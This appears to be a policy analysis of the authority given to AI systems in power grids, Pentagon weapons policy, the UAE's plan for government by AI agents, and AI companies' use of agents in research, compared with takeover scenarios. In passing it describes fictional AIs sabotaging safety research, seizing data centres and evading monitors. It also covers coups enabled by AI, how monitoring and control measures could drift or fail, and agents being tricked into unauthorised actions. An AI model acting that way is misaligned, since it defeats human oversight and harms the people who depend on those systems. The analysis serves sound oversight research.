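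An attacker could cause a disaster without controlling the whole grid, as the 2003 blackout showed. But being able to cause a blackout is not the same as having control, and an AI whose computers depended on the grid would have good reason to keep most of it running.

### What the Pentagon's directive allows

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier is only semi-autonomous.

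The directive allows autonomous weapons, but developers have to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each shot, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, but the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, although some organisations are calling for regulation or a ban.

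On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Breaking Defense quoted Shanahan, a veteran of such Pentagon debates, as saying that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply.

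The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for keeping AI use within civil-liberties law. These requirements provide for human oversight, but a system that acts alone can meet them if someone is able to correct it. Whether that person can do so in time depends on the weapon, and the memorandum sets no standard for timely correction.

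### Software that picks the targets

In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's definition misses the most important systems. People still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone, they write, but the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones will soon be able to select and engage targets itself. They want the directive to cover any such software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, supports a smaller change, tightening the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

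Bondar and Mande's wider definition would suit the comparison with takeover scenarios better. One drone that chooses its own target has little reach, but a program that chooses targets for thousands of drones would have wide reach, even if it never fired a weapon itself.

The Pentagon is investing heavily in AI for intelligence and targeting and in autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme of record. This in effect made it the central system in the Pentagon's plan to connect forces across all services. A group set up in late 2025 to develop autonomous warfare began with 225 million dollars, and the Pentagon requested about 54 billion dollars for it for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare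 Command under a four-star officer, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone. They say nobody has fielded a drone that does everything on its own, though Russia has come closest. Their main argument for more autonomy is that jamming or distance can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which makes most drones useless. A drone that can carry on without the link solves this problem, but its commander can't recall it while the link is down, which is when autonomy is most valuable.

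The Pentagon also plans to use AI in office work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported on 7 October that a pilot would use AI to manage how the department classifies and handles sensitive military information. This involves no weapons, but it could influence who sees what. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes a way to set limits for such a system. The deploying agency tests the AI on realistic tasks, collects its wrong answers, works out which tools and permissions would turn each one into harm, and restricts those. For example, an AI that gave a secret document too low a classification would do much less damage if it could only propose the label and could not send the document to a less secure network.

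Software development has a firmer rule. Under an instruction in force since 8 September, teams must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule addresses the route U3 uses to seize data centres in Joshua Clymer's story, as long as reviewers can keep up with the amount of code and recognise a well-hidden flaw.

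### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guidance issued that year alongside the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* barred government agencies from using AI in ways that would break the 2022 promise.

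Trump's 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which probably ended that prohibition. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex that might. This doesn't mean that anyone has given an AI a role in launching missiles, but a new president seems to have removed one of the clearest written limits on military AI by replacing a memorandum.

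The word "informing" in the 2022 promise matters as much as the part about the launch. Even under a rule that a person must give the order, an AI with no access to nuclear weapons could affect a decision to use them by filtering the warnings and intelligence that reach the president.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon spent much of 2026 in a dispute over whether an AI company may limit what the military does with its product. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use of the model, Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the continued use of Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed from military systems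 within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under a statute on sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge found that this statute didn't cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a statute that covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude.

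The government argues that soldiers can't depend on a tool whose maker may decide during a conflict that it shouldn't work. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this, writing that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform authorised functions, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Another argument is that decisions about lawful military force should stay with the government because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

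Anthropic worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and it stated its limits openly instead of sabotaging anything. The government's argument is also weaker if the danger comes from the government itself, because "any lawful use" depends on officials obeying the law and on courts being able to stop them in time if they don't.

The government has since turned its position into general policy. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Many observers see this as a response to the Anthropic case, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

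The rule has a mixed effect on the risk of an AI takeover. A developer that discovered a model was misaligned would have to convince officials before switching off the military's copy, which removes one quick way to revoke the model's authority. But an AI that had secretly taken control of its developer, as U3 does, would find it harder to send a corrupted update to the armed forces. The rule helps only if officials can tell what an update does before they approve it.

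### Does a seizure need the whole fleet?

In *AI 2027*, commanders worried about China give the AI its military role. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, considers a route that needs fewer people's cooperation. The paper mostly concerns human plotters, such as a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company.

The paper notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. A leader could demand such obedience openly, or the head of an AI company could have models built with a secret loyalty that they pass on to later models. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could also design new weapons or hack military robots already in service. In either of the last two cases, according to the paper, controlling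 a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

If they are right, seizing one country does not require fleet-wide control. But the argument depends heavily on the rest of the army staying out. Officers who doubt they can win may wait to see which side is winning, and human plotters can encourage them to wait with promotions, amnesties and a claim to legal authority. An AI acting openly would find it much harder to persuade them. It would probably need a human leader as a front, or have to disrupt communications and forge orders. Davidson and his co-authors recognise the possibility of a human front, and warn that plotters might use a misaligned AI that later takes power from them.

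The argument has other limits. All the risks the paper describes require AI much more capable than today's, and the loyalty risks also require armed forces and governments to have deployed it widely. A coup would also give its leaders control of only one state, and other countries would still have their own forces. The paper argues that a country with a large enough lead in AI might come to dominate the rest, but that adds another uncertain step.

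American forces currently have an accidental defence against an AI seizing control of them through a single system. According to CSIS, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own command software on top of Maven or alongside it, and drone makers supply separate systems for their own products. An AI that controlled one of these systems would have only a fraction of the force, and would need to control many more to keep the rest from intervening.

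Bondar and Mande see this fragmentation as a serious weakness in war and propose one government-owned layer of software that can direct approved drones from any service or supplier. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several providers would protect a country much less if one program controlled all their drones. The Pentagon could have both the common layer and the protection only if it divided command of that layer among several people, which would slow the decisions it wants to speed up.

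### Which rules bind

| Rule | Force | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's standards | Law for grid companies | NERC, with federal regulators |
| CISA's guidance on industrial AI | Advice | CISA and its partners; owners may ignore it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | The department's leaders, who can also waive some reviews |
| The June 2026 memorandum | Binding on agencies, but creates no right to sue | The president |
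| Human control of nuclear decisions | Statements and policy of past administrations | A later president |
| A company's limits on use | Contract terms and the model's training | The company; the government can stop buying |

The most specific limits on AI in power grids and armed forces are mostly the easiest to change. The binding rule for grids covers who staffs the control desk, while the detailed rules for AI in power plants are advice. The law of war binds commanders whichever weapons they use, but it has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. The detailed rules for AI weapons are policy that the officials in charge of the weapons can rewrite, and pressure to do so would be greatest during a war.

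### The six questions for grids and armed forces

| | Power grids | US armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One device, plant or control room | Many separate weapons and command systems, with Maven spreading across the services |
| Level of authority | Mostly recommends; small models act alone in some devices | Recommends targets; some weapons may act alone once someone activates them |
| Duration | No time limit in the guidance | One mission for most weapons; no time limit for command software |
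| Who can revoke it | The utility, if its staff can still run the equipment without AI | Commanders, if they can reach the system; a supplier needs government approval |
| Control over its own monitoring | The guidance calls for separate logging and alternative sensors, but nothing enforces this | The memorandum requires monitoring; public documents don't show who controls the logs |
| Origin | Granted, and accumulated through equipment purchases | Granted, by policy and by commanders |

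AI systems now have far less authority than they would need to control a whole power grid. Much of that gap comes from engineering and divided ownership, as well as from rules. In the armed forces the gap is narrowing because the Pentagon is deliberately paying to connect its systems and give them more autonomy. It hasn't announced a plan to let any one AI command them all.

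## The United Arab Emirates: half of government run by AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is planning to put AI agents to work across its federal ministries at about the same time, in areas from passports and tax to schools and health care. One cabinet directs the whole effort, whereas the US armed forces still run separate command systems and each power grid has its own operator. The UAE plan therefore comes closer than the others compared here to the reach an AI has in takeover scenarios.

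The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and the plan covers only the federal government, which employs about 80,000 people. Abu Dhabi, Dubai and the other emirates run their own administrations.

On 23 April 2026, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would move 50 percent of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, quotes him describing the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also calls AI an "executive partner" that will support decisions, make operations more efficient, evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time, which means it would partly be judging its own work.

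The government expects lower costs, higher productivity and faster services. It also sees a race between states. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told officials in May that governments that fall behind risk a widening gap in what they can do. The government assesses ministers and agency heads on how quickly they adopt agents, and links employees' AI training to promotion. Officials therefore have a stronger personal incentive to approve agents than to hold them back.

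### The strategy approved in November

The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November 2026. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy keeps the 50 percent target. The government also wants to train all 80,000 employees, run at least 90 percent of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure, halve the time operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 percent. An office that already gets more than 53 percent of its work right can't raise its accuracy by 90 percent, so the government probably means something else, such as a cut in errors.

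On the same day, the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal agencies can develop and run agents. It also told every agency to connect its services to Mira, an assistant that opens to the public in March 2027. Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

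The wording of the main target has become more modest. In April, the government spoke of autonomous decision-making, but by November it aimed for "models supported by Agentic AI". The November wording would cover an official who decides every case with an agent's help, which the April wording would hardly do.

### What counts as half

In WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026), Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who leads the project, sets a target of 50 percent for internal operations such as human resources, finance, procurement and audit, and a separate target of 50 percent for public services.

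The government doesn't explain in its announcements how to measure either. It could count services, transactions or hours of work, and the results might differ greatly. In September, it reported 1,633 digital services and more than 308 million digital transactions over the previous year. An agency could convert half its services and affect few people if it chose the ones people rarely use.

Each agency has a team, headed by its minister or chief, that sets its own targets and indicators, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). In August, the government gave 43 federal entities a guide with common definitions of agentic AI and criteria for classifying their systems, according to Al Bayan's *إطلاق نظام عمل ودليل «الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد» في الحكومة*. The guide should stop an agency from calling a simple chatbot an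 agent. It doesn't settle how much of a passport renewal an agent must do before the service counts as converted, and the performance of the people doing the counting depends on the answer.

Al Olama explained in October where the number came from, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Officials mapped all government services and judged that about 70 percent could tolerate some use of AI. The government excluded the other 30 percent because the risk of a mistake was higher than it would accept. If the target of half is also a share of all services, the government has to convert about five in seven eligible services to reach it.

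Two of the most powerful government bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, each have a higher target of 75 percent, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. That is more than the share of services Al Olama considers suitable across the whole government, although these two bodies may do less work that directly affects the public.

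In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, thought the 50 percent target was achievable if it means services that use AI in some way, particularly simple services with many users. He thought trust and accountability problems would hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC expected redesigning rules and procedures to be the hardest part and to take several years. He was more confident about computing power, which the UAE largely has.

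### Results so far

The government launched its first four agents in May, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) mostly describes them as helping staff. The customer service agent, for example, gives employees quicker access to information. The technical support agent also manages IT services, which could bring it closer to administrative control than the other three, depending on its permissions, which the government hasn't described.

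Al Gergawi said in May that his ministry already ran about 140 AI assistants. Al Olama said in Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) that half of federal employees had completed their AI training by October. Also in October, a ministerial council reviewed the results of connecting ministries to FedAI, but Emarat Al Youm's *منصور بن زايد* (2026) includes no figures.

These numbers measure activity. Seven months into the two-year period, the government had not announced a count of converted services, any measured savings of time or money, or an error rate for any agent.

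### What agents may decide alone

Agents may have more freedom in low-risk services such as renewing documents. For higher-risk work, Al Olama compared the permissions he has in mind to those in a bank, where one employee enters a payment, another approves it, and larger sums need more senior approval. Agents may not make any decision that could affect a person's livelihood. He called this a red line, "especially at this point", because nobody yet knows what the technology can do, so the government could relax the rule as it gains confidence.

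This rule is hard to reconcile with the plans for Mira. Work permits are among the first services Mira will handle, and a foreign worker's livelihood depends on one. Perhaps Mira will only collect documents and leave the decision to an official. Or perhaps it will be allowed to approve straightforward applications but have to pass any likely refusal to a person. That would be a sensible way to apply the red line, since an approval rarely causes anyone to lose a job. The government hasn't said which it intends.

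Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, who called the plan reckless, imagine a similar case in *Beware of Government by AI*, in which a migrant worker loses legal status because a system can't read his employer's filings. They base their warning on real cases. In the Netherlands, a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for supposed debts. Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms to assess home care, and some severely disabled people had their care cut by 20 to 50 percent.

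In each case, officials let one system inside one agency make accusations or cuts that people then had to prove wrong. None of these systems was an agent of the kind the UAE is buying, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such agents make mistakes. They are better evidence of how long a government can keep acting on a machine's mistakes. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh wrote before Al Olama described the red line. If agencies apply it strictly, it would exclude all three uses, because a benefit payment is clearly part of a livelihood.

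### Who answers for an agent, and who can stop it

Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying at the October panel that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes almost the same words to another panelist, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital economy minister. If WAM is right, the statement isn't UAE policy. The cabinet's May framework is firmer evidence of UAE policy because it makes the minister or head of each agency lead its AI team. This establishes who runs the project, but a person whose application was wrongly rejected would also need to know which official can correct the mistake. In Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo says Gulf governments should designate an owner for each AI system. He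 finds their rules stronger as written than in daily operation.

The main safeguard is what Al Olama calls a control tower. Every federal AI agent must connect to it, and it logs each action and each "thought", meaning the reasoning the agent produces as it works. People and other AI agents audit these logs continuously. The government handles 308 million transactions a year, or about ten every second. If agents took over a tenth of them, human auditors could read only a small sample, and AI auditors would have to do most of the checking. The logged reasoning also helps only if it reflects what leads the agent to act.

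Al Olama describes observing the agents but not intervening. The federal announcements don't specify who can halt an agent, how quickly they could do it, or how the government would reverse an agent's decisions. Doumba mentioned the ability to reverse agents' actions, but as general advice. The emirate of Abu Dhabi is more explicit about its own government. In Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026), Najyb Al Maskari, who is responsible for cybersecurity there, lists the ability to shut down a misbehaving model among the protections for more than 50 entities.

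Al Maskari worries most about attackers who trick an agent into doing something that appears authorised, such as transferring money. A log would record that transfer as ordinary work, so an auditor would have to notice that the request made no sense to catch it.

### One platform, many models

FedAI gives agencies a shared platform for building agents. They can choose their own models and tools and run open models on government-controlled computers, according to WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء*. The first 17 partners include Microsoft, Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM, the Canadian AI company Cohere, and the Abu Dhabi group G42 and its companies Presight and Core42. The platform is partly meant to replace employees' unregulated use of online AI tools, which would improve security.

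The control tower is the one part that every federal agent must use. The government hasn't said that every agent must run on FedAI, and its 90 percent target for secure infrastructure leaves room for exceptions. The announcements also don't mention a common identity service for agents, although the UAE has one for people, called UAE Pass. Without such a service for agents, the logs might record that a ministry's account approved a document but not which of several agents used the account. Evin McMullen, who runs a digital identity company and so has a commercial interest, makes this argument in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. McMullen also wants officials to be able to revoke an agent's authority in one place and have every system refuse the agent immediately.

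A shared platform could let one official cut off every copy of an agent at once. Suppose several ministries use the same agent to check documents, and it starts accepting forgeries. If all the copies got their model and permissions through FedAI, the official could cut them off there, whereas if each ministry had bought and installed the agent separately, someone would have to contact them all, find every copy and remove its access.

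This works only if agents depend on the platform while they are running, and the published descriptions don't make clear whether they do. The cabinet describes FedAI's National AI Gateway as a single secure point of access. In WAM's Arabic report on the partners, agencies use the gateway to look up approved suppliers, solutions and technical requirements, which sounds more like a catalogue. Closing a catalogue wouldn't stop an agent that a ministry had already installed, and neither could a control tower that only receives logs.

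If agents do depend on FedAI, a fault there could affect dozens of agencies at once, much as CrowdStrike's file reached all its customers. An intruder with administrative control of the platform might be able to affect as many. Agencies can also share finished solutions, which saves money but copies any flaws from one ministry to another. Agencies can choose their own models, which gives some protection unless most choose the same one.

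The platform will also become harder to switch off as the plan succeeds. A shutdown today would mostly inconvenience staff, but in 2028 it could halt permits, passports and procurement at once, and the cabinet might leave a suspicious agent running for some time to avoid that. The government could reduce this risk by making sure that employees can still do the work without agents, as CISA advises power companies to do, but so far its training programme is about using agents.

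### The six questions for the UAE plan

| | What the government has announced | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Half of federal operations and services, across 43 entities | What counts as converted; the emirates have their own plans |
| Level of authority | Mostly supports staff; may act alone in low-risk services; no decisions on livelihoods | Where livelihood begins |
| Duration | A two-year deadline for adoption | Whether any agent's authority expires |
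| Who can revoke it | Nobody named | Whether the platform or each agency can stop an agent, and how fast |
| Control over its own monitoring | Logs go to the control tower, and people and AI audit them | Who can change the logs, and whether any agent could |
| Origin | Granted by the cabinet, then by each agency | Who keeps track of the total as agencies add agents |

The plan covers nearly as many sectors as the takeover scenarios, but it gives AI agents much less authority in each, and the services the government has named are civilian.

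In September the cabinet also introduced the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 assistants that analyse policies and draft laws, monitor how agencies carry out decisions, and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The Advisor cannot make decisions. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 also starts out as an adviser to senior officials, who come to rely on it for hours a day. The UAE's ministers can extend agents to the excluded 30 percent of services or relax the red line, and they might consult the Advisor on either decision.

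## Inside AI companies: agents that build the next models

In both *AI 2027* and Joshua Clymer's story, the AI gains control of the company that developed it before it controls anything else, so the closest present-day comparison is the work that AI agents already do inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this work in 2026. Each company measured itself, and the figures mostly cover how much work agents do, which is easier to measure than how much authority they have.

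### How much of the work agents do

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025. The 2026 figure includes all merged code that Claude wrote, even if an engineer specified it closely and then checked it. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

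In September, Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research and engineering work on a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work was at AL5.

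Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that it is risky to have AI evaluate work that AI did. The rise is probably real, but the exact figure is less reliable.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so time spent on a dead end counts as much as time spent solving the problem. Until June, agents had worked fewer workdays than the staff.

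OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic has Claude judge whether coding sessions went well.

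OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, but describes what it could do without specifying what it would be allowed to change. The company also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors.

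### What outsiders have been able to check

METR, whose estimate of Anthropic's progress shortened the AI 2027 team's timelines, has examined the company's evidence more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic's best-known productivity figure also comes from a poll. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

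It is also unclear how much faster AI would improve if researchers worked faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. If that guess is closer to the truth, a company could reach dangerous rates of progress while its own estimate still showed a wide margin.

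METR's later work supports the more worried side. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI R&D at Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's redactions keep other researchers from fully checking the result.

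On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic's warning system for automated research responded late, which resembles OpenBrain's difficulty acting on ambiguous evidence in *AI 2027*.

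### Doing the work and holding authority

None of these measures captures how much authority the agents have. An agent could write all of a program's code without being able to deploy it, while one that did a tiny share of the year's work could have enough access to disrupt the whole company.

Anthropic describes a case of the second kind. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster, the large group of connected computers that ran the jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. Claude's authority depended on what "cluster access" meant, which could be anything from reading logs to changing settings on every machine.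 The engineer had an understandable reason to grant access generously, because every hour of delay kept the jobs from running.

The fullest outside description of what internal agents are allowed to do comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical AI company's controls from public material, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. In their reconstruction, agents can write code and run ordinary commands without asking, but a person usually has to approve unusual commands and review an agent's code before the company merges it. At least some agents run in restricted environments, and extra controls protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Carlucci and colleagues warn that some of these controls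 are reasonable assumptions and that no company necessarily uses all of them.

People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It sorted its agents' output using a list of research tasks that Epoch AI proposed as a common vocabulary, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This finding is better evidence than the statement alone, but an agent could influence a decision with a short recommendation that would barely change the count.

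### Agents that oversee other agents

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed code changes before the company merges them. Anthropic estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But if Claude writes four-fifths of the code, it has probably written some of the software that monitors Claude, so human review matters more for that software than for an ordinary feature.

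Anthropic also monitors what agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot.

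A second system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see roughly one in a million through this channel. Engineers also supervise their own agents, so people see a much larger share overall. This still partly resembles the arrangement in Clymer's story, where copies of U3 monitor U3. It works only as long as the automated monitors are reliable and don't make the same mistakes as the agents.

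Agents are beginning to do research on AI oversight. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

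People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents couldn't just declare success. In the scenarios, Agent-4 and U3 both sabotage safety research, so companies that give agents such research would need to keep at least the scoring, and the machines that calculate it, out of the agents' reach.

### A safety-engineering study of a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues went beyond describing controls and asked whether people could still lose control with all of them in place. They defined loss of control as being unable to reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They used methods from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where accidents can happen even when no single part has failed.

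One study applied a method called STECA to the published record, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It treated these documents as the plan for a control system, checked who was supposed to do what, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents describe access controls and monitoring in fair detail, but don't name anyone responsible for keeping the rules behind those controls up to date. They also don't say who has the authority to pause or restrict an agent or to reduce deployment, though somebody has the authority to expand it.

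Next, they used STPA, which models a system as controllers giving commands and receiving feedback. In their model, safety staff and engineers control the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. One danger is that a command to stop the agent arrives after it has done the damage. This can happen without anything breaking, if the warning is delayed or lost, or if staff recognise the problem but the company takes too long to decide.

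FRAM, the last method, looks for trouble in ordinary variation. It produced four patterns:

- **Drift.** Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that never catch anything and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each step makes sense, but safeguards that should back each other up weaken together.
- **A new model.** The company upgrades its agent overnight, while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one.
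- **A codebase full of the agent's work.** The agent's code and tests become the standard against which people and later agents judge new code. Any systematic bias in the agent then becomes part of the check.
- **Persuasive explanations.** A reviewer reads the agent's reasons along with its code, and tends to confirm what the agent says it did instead of judging the code independently.

The study doesn't show that any of this is happening. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to examine a generic company, and did not estimate how likely any of the patterns are. They note that other analysts might draw the system differently, and that someone may be doing a job even if public documents don't name them. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, so they call the results candidates.

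The study relied on descriptions in which Anthropic and OpenAI monitored agents only after a session had ended, so a reviewer might approve code before the monitor reported a problem. Anthropic now screens each action before it runs, which partly solves this problem. The screening doesn't help with drift, because someone still has to maintain the rules that the monitor enforces.

FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do the job properly, so it can't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The patterns are worrying for takeover scenarios because they can occur without such an agent. A company could weaken its own safeguards over a year or two, and a misaligned model that arrived later would need less skill to get past them.

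Carlucci and colleagues want companies to report how their controls work over time, for instance how many permission exceptions exist and how old they are, and to give sensitive details only to an auditor. Figures like these would measure accumulated authority much better than the share of code that AI writes.

### The six questions inside AI companies

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Code and experiments at one company; about 30,000 agents at once on one platform | Code and experiments in one company's research organisation |
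| Level of authority | Acts alone within limits, under a monitor that can block actions | Acts alone within limits; people often step in on longer tasks |
| Duration | Tasks end, but permissions and exceptions may outlast them | The same |
| Who can revoke it | The company; the monitor can block single actions | The company, which temporarily shut down its training service in July |
| Control over its own monitoring | Claude reviews code and has probably written some monitoring software | Agents write research code; people decide on pauses and deployment |
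| Origin | Granted, and probably accumulating | Granted, and in July partly taken |

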